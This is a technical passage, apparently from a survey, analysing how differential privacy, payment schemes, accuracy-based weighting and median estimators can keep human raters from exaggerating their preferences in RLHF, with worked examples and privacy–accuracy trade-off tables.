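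But a choice between A and B alone wouldn't penalize the exaggeration in the earlier example, because the exaggerating raters do prefer A. The method of Nissim and colleagues requires that any two different preferences lead to different best choices in at least one case. The company could meet this requirement with a choice between A alone and B with a gift card worth 0.5 to the rater. Someone who claims to value A at 1 and B at 0 would then get A, worth 0.55 to them, instead of B and the card, worth 0.95, and so would lose 0.4 by exaggerating.

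This works only if raters want to use the assistant themselves. The seller of hiking boots wants other people to see the brand, and wouldn't mind owning an assistant that recommends it. A hired rater may never use the assistant.

Binding people to their reports can also destroy the privacy that made binding possible because, as Xiao notes, restricting what people can do afterwards reveals what they reported. If the company refuses to sell to someone at a price of 1, anyone who sees the refusal learns that person's report. This is less of a problem for a personal assistant if only its owner can see how it behaves.

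Xiao found a way to combine privacy with exact truthfulness when people can submit only a few different reports. The method counts how many people submitted each report, then adds random noise to each count, along with a fixed number of imaginary people to keep it from becoming negative. It then applies an exactly truthful rule to the resulting counts. Whatever the noise is, each person faces a truthful rule applied to a slightly different population, so lying can't help.

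With ten possible reports, a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the method adds about 1,600 imaginary raters. They would outnumber 1,000 real raters but make little difference among 100,000. The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible reports grows. A rater giving 50 binary labels has $2^{50}$ possible reports, about a quadrillion. The method also has to start from an exactly truthful rule, and few such rules exist without payments.

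### Charging raters for their influence

Payments make a much more general solution possible. Huang and Kannan attach a payment to the exponential mechanism that keeps it private and makes honesty exactly optimal for any values raters may have. Let $\nu$ be the probabilities of the outcomes when Rater 1 takes part, and $\nu_{-1}$ the probabilities without Rater 1's report. When one report can change the total by at most 1, their payment formula simplifies to

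$$\text{payment} \;=\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu \,\|\, \nu_{-1}\big).$$

Rater 1 pays more the further the report moves the probabilities. The proof uses the same mathematics as KL-regularised policy training. Rater 1 wants the distribution $\nu$ that maximises expected value minus the payment. This distribution is proportional to $\nu_{-1}(o)\,e^{\varepsilon v(o)/2}$, where $v(o)$ is Rater 1's true value for outcome $o$. If Rater 1 reports those values honestly, the exponential mechanism samples the outcome from exactly this distribution.

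We can apply this to a rater who values A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 when all the other reports add up to a tie. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and compare each report with not taking part:

| | Increase in the probability of A | Benefit | Payment | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 0.00125 | 0.000125 | 0.00006 | +0.00006 |
| Exaggerated report | 0.0125 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 | −0.005 |

Exaggerating gives a rater ten times as much influence but has about a hundred times the downside, so it is no longer worthwhile. This is also true when the other 599 raters in the larger group exaggerate, so the bad outcome in the earlier example is not stable.

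The reward for honesty can still be very small. If all the other raters in that example report honestly, a rater who exaggerates loses less than a billionth. Payments remove the advantage of lying, but they don't give raters a strong reason to think carefully about their reports.

Each rater also has to report a value for every possible policy and care only about the average result, regardless of risk. The payments can reveal reports, so Huang and Kannan suggest adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of order $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that noise is around ten times the whole range of utilities, while the honest rater's payment was 0.00006. Computing the payments requires summing over all outcomes, and Huang and Kannan know of no efficient way to do this in general.

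Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, study resources such as electricity. They estimate each person's costs from comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, rather than asking for exact values. They then use Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, which depend on how a person's participation affects everyone else's costs. The method adds no noise for privacy. It is only approximately truthful because the estimates contain errors. The most that someone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of comparisons each person answers.

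The theorem is hard to use for large reward models because it assumes costs that are linear in $d$ features and requires more than $d(d+1)/2$ comparisons from each rater. Each rater would have to make at least 56 comparisons for ten features and more than 500,000 for a thousand.

### Paying for labels that match

Other schemes pay people according to how their labels relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents one for single comparisons and names RLHF as a use. Suppose Rater 1 compares response A with B, Rater 2 compares C with B, and Rater 3 compares C with A. If A is better than B, people should choose C over B more often than C over A. Rater 1 therefore gets a bonus when Raters 1 and 2 both choose the first response in their pair or both choose the second, and an equal penalty when Raters 1 and 3 do so.

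Suppose Rater 1 believes that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and that C's is halfway between them. With a bonus or penalty of 2 points, and no points for the opposite result, the average payment is 0.49 points for choosing A and −0.49 for choosing B. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, so each rater does best by being honest if the others are. No other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more.

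This analysis assumes that raters care only about the payment. A private learner could make the scheme work for raters who also care about the policy. Suppose the best policy is worth \$100 more to Rater 1 than the worst, and the company protects each comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.002$. Rater 1 can gain at most 10 cents through the policy from each false label and, in the example, loses 0.98 points. If a point is worth 11 cents, lying doesn't pay, and an honest rater earns about \$2.70 for 50 labels like this one. Without privacy, a single decisive label could be worth \$100, so the company would have to pay more than \$100 per point.

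The calculation depends on a clear difference between the two responses. If A's reward is only 0.1 higher than B's, the points at stake fall to about a tenth of what they were, and the company must pay ten times as much for each point.

More seriously, the scheme assumes a single quality ranking that all raters observe with some error. A rater who honestly disagrees with most people may lose money by saying so. The payments also don't prevent exaggeration, because a rater who knows which response most people consider better earns the most by choosing it every time rather than 73% of the time.

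Many payment schemes also make honesty the best choice only for raters who care about their average payment. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) looked for schemes with a stronger property, that honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score. An honest rater then does best under any rule that pays more for higher scores, such as a bonus for passing a threshold. The researchers found that no existing scheme naturally had this property without strong assumptions, and they designed one for binary labels.

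*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) achieves the same property for rankings by paying a rater for each pair of items that a randomly chosen peer puts in the same order. Raters must rank some of the same items and share an underlying order, so the scheme has the same difficulty with honest disagreement.

Qiu, Liu and Wang (2022), in *Truthful Generalized Linear Models*, combine payments of this kind with differential privacy. Their results cover logistic regression, which is used to fit Bradley–Terry labels. They split people into two groups, fit a private model to each, and pay each person according to how well their report agrees with the other group's model. Honesty is approximately the best choice for nearly everyone if most others are honest.

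Qiu and colleagues' total payments approach zero as the number of people grows, but for their main examples they assume each person's privacy cost is proportional to $\varepsilon^4$. If it were proportional to $\varepsilon$, total payments in their linear regression example would grow with the number of people. They also assume that people care about payments and privacy but not about the fitted model, which excludes raters who would want to manipulate it.

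### Rewarding accurate raters with more weight

Companies can also reward raters with influence instead of money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies models that answer questions whose true answers become known later, such as those about traffic. Raters report how likely it is that one response is correct, and their weight in later rounds depends on their accuracy.

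Whether a rater gains by lying depends on the exact weighting rule. Hao and Duan give an example in which the truth is either 0 or 1, and a rater gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of it, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability of 1 is 0.6 gets an average weight of 0.3 by reporting 0.6, but 0.6 by reporting 0.8. Their own method reduces each weight in proportion to the squared error, so the same rater minimises the expected loss by reporting exactly 0.6.

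Hao and Duan assume that raters want to maximise their total weight over time. They don't consider raters who want weight to push the model towards a particular answer. The method also needs a correct answer to check against, which doesn't exist for matters of taste. It gives the most accurate rater more and more weight, which increases that rater's influence on the model, whereas differential privacy has to limit that influence.

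## Choosing the privacy parameter: incentive bound against accuracy

A company can add noise instead of paying raters to be honest, but the incentive theorem alone doesn't determine how much noise to add. That choice also requires the accuracy results. Neither the work on incentives nor the work on private RLHF combines the two, so the calculations below are not from any published paper, and they depend on the assumptions of both.

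### From a limit on gain to a number of raters

Let $\eta$ be the largest gain from lying that the company will tolerate, on a scale where a rater's best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. Setting the tight bound $\tanh(\varepsilon_r/2)$ equal to $\eta$ and solving gives

$$\varepsilon_r = \ln\frac{1+\eta}{1-\eta} \approx 2\eta .$$

A cap of 5% therefore requires a rater-level $\varepsilon_r$ of about 0.1. If each of $k$ raters labels $m$ comparisons, group privacy turns this into $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_r/m$ per comparison. We can then put that value into the error rate that Cho and Sun proved for a policy trained on a private reward model, and divide the privacy term by the ordinary statistical term:

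$$\frac{\beta d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)}{\beta d/n} = \frac{1}{n\varepsilon^2} = \frac{m}{k\,\varepsilon_r^2} \approx \frac{m}{4k\eta^2} .$$

The number of features and the strength of the KL penalty cancel out of the ratio of privacy error to statistical error. With 50 comparisons per rater and a 5% cap, the two errors are equal at about 5,000 raters, the crossover given earlier. With 1,000 raters, the privacy error is five times the statistical error. Halving the cap requires four times as many raters to keep the same ratio.

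The next table gives the ratio of privacy error to statistical error, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Raters | Comparisons each | 1% cap | 5% cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 12,500 | 500 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 125 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The first four rows all describe 50,000 comparisons. For a fixed total, the ratio grows with the square of $m$, so how the comparisons are divided among raters matters far more than how many there are. Zhang, Lei and colleagues found a milder effect in the noise their rater-level method, AUP-RLHF, needed for a summarisation task. With total data fixed and $\varepsilon_r = 1$, the noise rose from 0.37 when each person supplied 5 labels to 2.43 when each supplied 50, because each training batch contained fewer people.

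### How much of the improvement survives

The ratio leaves out constants, which turned out to be in the thousands, and it compares two errors that might both be harmless. A company would rather know how much of the benefit of preference training it will lose.

We can estimate this for the simple case used earlier, with a linear reward, ten features, raters close to indifferent and a trusted company that adds Gaussian noise once to the total of the labels. The company can set the noise by the gain directly, without going through $\varepsilon$. By the earlier formula for Gaussian noise, $m$ false labels gain at most $\eta$ if the standard deviation is $s = m/z$, where $2\Phi(z) - 1 = \eta$. For a 5% cap, $z$ is 0.063 and $s$ is about $16m$. The typical error that this noise causes in a reward gap is

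$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,d\,s}{km} = \frac{2\sqrt2\,d}{z\,k},$$

which is about $451/k$ for ten features. As before, the number of comparisons per rater drops out, because the noise has to grow as fast as the data.

An error of $h$ in the reward gap lowers the policy's value by about $\beta h^2/8$, as before. By the same approximation, a policy that responds correctly to a gap of $g$ has a value about $\beta g^2/8$ higher than the reference policy's. The noise therefore removes a fraction of about $h^2/g^2$ of the possible improvement, where a typical $g$ in this example is 0.45.

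| Raters | 1% cap | 5% cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 100% | 102% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 102% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

If the loss exceeds 100% of the improvement from preference training, the company would do better to skip the training. With 1,000 raters and a 5% cap, the privacy noise wipes out the whole improvement, while sampling error removes only 0.4% of it if each rater labels 50 comparisons. The privacy loss is therefore about 250 times the sampling loss, whereas the ratio without constants is 5. With 10,000 raters the true ratio is still 25, but the company loses only 1% of the improvement. Leaving out the constants therefore underestimates how many raters are needed before privacy error stops dominating, and overstates how much that dominance matters.

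Setting the noise according to the gain also reduces the number of raters needed to bring the error from noise down to 0.05 at this cap, from about 56,000 under group privacy to about 9,000.

These results depend heavily on the number of features $d$, which is ten here. The number of raters needed to keep the same share of the improvement is proportional to $d^{3/2}$, so a reward model with 1,000 features would need 5 million raters instead of 5,000. A company that wants a tight cap has a strong reason to use a small reward head or to compress the features before fitting one.

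### A real group of raters

Most public preference datasets don't record who made each comparison. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents one that does, built from conversations between people around the world and 21 language models. Of the 1,500 people who answered an initial survey, 1,396 held a total of 8,011 conversations. They wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses on a sliding scale. They earned £9 an hour whatever ratings they gave, the kind of flat payment the incentive theorem requires.

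In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models responded. In the 19,161 later turns, the participant rated two responses from the model they had liked best. Four ratings give six comparisons and two ratings give one, so the dataset contains at most 67,227 comparisons, or about 48 per person. (Ties and missing responses lower the count somewhat.)

A 5% cap then requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.002 per comparison, and the privacy error is 3.4 times the statistical error. If the company kept only one comparison from each turn, the ratio would fall to 1.4, but only because the statistical error would grow. In the ten-feature example with 1,396 raters, about half of the possible improvement is lost at a 5% cap and 3% at a 20% cap. These figures are optimistic for PRISM, since people who write their own prompts can influence the reward model through more than their labels.

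The most active people can also supply more comparisons than the average. Kirk and colleagues asked participants to hold six conversations and vary their length between two and ten turns. Someone who always used all ten turns would supply 90 comparisons. If the company sets its noise for 48 comparisons, group privacy allows that person a gain of up to 9%, so the company must either discard some of their comparisons or add more noise for everyone.

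PRISM contains no sign that its participants lied, and they had little reason to think they would influence a future model. Their preferences did differ. In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on screen.

### What published privacy levels mean for incentives

Cho and Sun tested $\varepsilon$ values of 0.5, 1 and 2 per comparison record, and Jiang and colleagues tested the same range per label. The next table shows the most a rater could gain at those levels, depending on how many comparisons the rater supplies.

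| $\varepsilon$ per comparison | 1 comparison | 2 comparisons | 5 comparisons | 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

None of these values guarantees a 5% cap even for someone who labels once, and for a rater with 50 comparisons they guarantee nothing.

The table can overstate the gain from mislabelling a single comparison. Randomised response reaches the limit in the first column, but Gaussian noise usually keeps the gain below the limit for its $\varepsilon$, because most of that $\varepsilon$ covers very rare outcomes. If the company adds Gaussian noise once, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, one false label gains at most 0.04 in the linear case, though fifty false labels can still gain 0.99.

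The same formula explains why such values seem to reduce accuracy so little. Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 comparisons, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the privacy error should be about 0.0001 times the statistical error, again ignoring constants. If 640 raters had supplied 50 comparisons each, a 5% cap would have required $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and raised the ratio to 7.8, 62,500 times as high. A company can't get both the small accuracy loss in these experiments and the theorem's strong incentive guarantee, because they occur at different values of $\varepsilon$.

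Protecting whole raters didn't close this gap in the experiment by Zhang, Lei and colleagues. When they trained the language model Gemma-2-2B with AUP-RLHF, it won 39% of comparisons with the same model before preference training at $\varepsilon_r = 3$ and 63% at $\varepsilon_r = 8$. Training therefore helped only at a privacy level that hardly restrains raters from misreporting.

The theory for AUP-RLHF is more encouraging. In its error bound, the ratio of privacy error to statistical error (both squared, to match a loss in policy value) is about $d/(k\varepsilon_r^2)$. The number of comparisons per rater no longer appears, so the method should beat group privacy when raters label more comparisons than the reward model has features. With ten features and $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$, the two errors are equal at 1,000 raters. But the theorem also requires a minimum number of raters in each part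 of the data, nearly 4,000 in this case.

The method adds less noise by relying on raters to agree. At each step it compares the average gradients of every pair of raters, and it stops training if fewer than about 80% of the pairs are similar. Otherwise it drops any rater whose average gradient is similar to those of fewer than half the batch.

Suppose a minority wants something clearly different from everyone else. If it makes up 30% of raters, only 58% of pairs agree ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$), and training stops. If it makes up 10%, 82% of pairs agree, so training continues without the minority. An honest dissenter then has no influence, and might do better by copying the majority on most questions to avoid being dropped. The bound still limits how much the dissenter can gain this way, but the method works best when raters agree, which makes it a poor fit for raters who have a reason to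 lie.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Accuracy is much easier to achieve if the company needs raters only to choose among finished policies. Suppose each of $k$ raters gives every policy on a list $S$ a value between 0 and 1, and the exponential mechanism picks one according to the totals. A policy whose average value is $t$ below the best has probability at most $e^{-k\varepsilon t/2}$ of being picked. With 10,000 raters, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 100 policies, the chance of picking any policy that is 0.02 or more below the best is at most $100\,e^{-10}$, or about 0.5%.

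From this kind of argument, Nissim and colleagues give a limit on the expected loss in average value:

$$\frac{4}{k\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{k\,\varepsilon\,|S|}{2},$$

which is about 0.04 in the same example. The earlier entropy limit, $2\ln|S|/(k\varepsilon)$, is tighter, at about 0.009.

We can combine the tighter limit with the incentive bound for this mechanism, $\tanh(\varepsilon/4)$. A cap of $\eta$ allows $\varepsilon$ to be at least $4\eta$, so

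$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\ln|S|}{2k\eta}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{loss} \times \eta \;\le\; \frac{\ln|S|}{2k} .$$

This directly answers the complaint that nothing fixes $\varepsilon$. The number of raters and the length of the list determine the product of the incentive bound and the accuracy loss, and the company decides how to divide it between them. With 100 policies and 1,000 raters, a 5% incentive bound guarantees an accuracy loss of at most 0.046. With 10,000 raters, the loss is at most 0.0046. To minimize the sum of the two, the company should set each to $\sqrt{\ln|S|/(2k)}$, which is 0.048 for 1,000 raters and 0.015 for 10,000. The best $\varepsilon$ therefore falls with the square root of the number of raters.

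Lengthening the list from 100 policies to a million would only triple the loss, but each rater would find it hard to value a million policies.

Kirk and colleagues ran a non-private version of this choice, in which groups of 10 to 100 people picked a favourite from PRISM's 21 models by average rating. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the wider population liked less. If all 1,396 participants had rated every model (each rated 14 models on average), the exponential mechanism could have enforced a 5% cap while lowering the chosen model's average rating by at most about 2 points on a 100-point scale. With 100 participants, that bound would have been 30 points.

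The saving comes from choosing a policy from a list, which is easier than training one, but the list may not include a policy as good as training could have found. The company also has to produce the candidates without these raters' data, or count the privacy loss from that stage too. The cap applies to each rater separately, so it doesn't stop a large group from exaggerating its preferences at the same time.

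### What exact truthfulness would cost

A company might prefer a strategyproof method, under which raters gain nothing by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, every strategyproof RLHF method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, no matter how much data it uses.

The proof treats the choice of a response as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or always chooses between the same two options. Either kind of rule can lead to low average welfare. Suppose the rule follows Rater 1, and response A is worth 1 to Rater 1 and nothing to the other 99 raters, while response B is worth 0.99 to Rater 1 and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks A, and average welfare is 0.01 instead of almost 1. If the rule can choose only between two fixed responses, both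 may be worth almost nothing to anyone.

Letting a randomly drawn rater decide is also strategyproof, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favorite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and a compromise response is worth 0.99 to everyone. Whoever is drawn picks their favorite, so average welfare is again 0.01.

This proof does not apply to approximate truthfulness, because the voting theorem covers only rules under which a rater never gains by lying. In the last example, honest reports give the compromise a total of 99 and each pet response a total of 1. The exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ picks the compromise 99.4% of the time. Average welfare is 0.98, almost a hundred times higher than under exact truthfulness, and no rater can gain more than 0.05 by lying.

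### A median instead of noise

Kleine Buening and colleagues also designed a method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that limits the gain from lying without adding noise. It fits separate reward weights to each rater by maximum likelihood and surrounds each fit with a region of plausible weights. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, many medians are possible, and the method picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

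A median is robust to exaggeration. If three raters give politeness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. The third rater can claim a weight of 5 without changing it, and can move it only by claiming less than 0.5, which lowers it further from 0.9. The median also protects against the lie in the earlier example, where one of eleven raters claimed to care only about an irrelevant feature. The other ten give that feature a weight of 0, so the median stays at 0 and response A still wins.

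With exact weights and the right kind of policy space, lying would gain nothing. Estimation errors can move the median, though, which leaves a possible gain of order

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

up to logarithms. Here $m$ is the number of comparisons from each rater, and $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly Rater $i$'s comparisons cover the policies that the method might choose. Adding raters doesn't shrink this bound. With ten features and $\kappa_i = 1$, a 5% cap would take about 4,000 comparisons from each rater. If every feature list has length at most 1, $\kappa_i$ can easily be about $\sqrt{d/2}$, which raises the number to 20,000. These figures leave out an unknown constant.

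The method also needs a policy space that lets the company adjust the average level of each feature independently. The opening example breaks this condition because only the response with no politeness offered more brevity, so a rater could lie about politeness to get more brevity. If the company can set the two separately, a lie about politeness changes only politeness, and the rater gains nothing by lying.

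Average welfare falls short of the best by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}},$$

again up to constants and logarithms, where $\kappa^*$ measures coverage of the best policy alone. The factor of $k$ in the second term is severe. With 100 raters, ten features and $\kappa^* = 1$, reducing that term to 0.1 would take 10 million comparisons from each rater. The best known lower bound is only $\sqrt{d/m}$, so the method may do much better than this in practice.

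The first term describes how quickly the median approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This convergence happens only if the population's median and average preferences are the same. In the earlier case, 600 raters slightly prefer policy A and 400 strongly prefer B. The median rater prefers A, so the method picks A however much data it has, even though B's average value is twice as high. Using the median prevents exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but in this case it leads to the same choice that exaggeration would have.

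Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that their method's welfare bound still holds if raters follow any weakly dominant strategy, even a dishonest one. A company that uses a differentially private reward model has no such guarantee when a small lie is the dominant strategy for hundreds of raters.

### Which method fits which raters

A private reward model suits a company with a small reward head and tens of thousands of users who each click a few times and differ in how much they care. Privacy noise requires many raters, and collecting more labels from each one doesn't help. The median suits a standing panel of perhaps a few dozen experts who each label thousands of comparisons on a few features that the company can adjust separately. It requires many labels from each rater, and adding raters gives little extra protection. The median is also safer if the company expects everyone to exaggerate.

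Exact truthfulness makes sense when the company is choosing between only two policies and is willing to ignore how strongly people feel, because a simple majority vote is then enough.

Many companies would fall between these cases, with perhaps 1,000 raters, 50 comparisons each and a reward model with 1,000 features. At a 5% cap, the privacy noise would be too large for the reward model to be useful, and the median's bound on the gain would exceed 1. Such a company could still train several candidate policies on other data and let the 1,000 raters choose among them privately.
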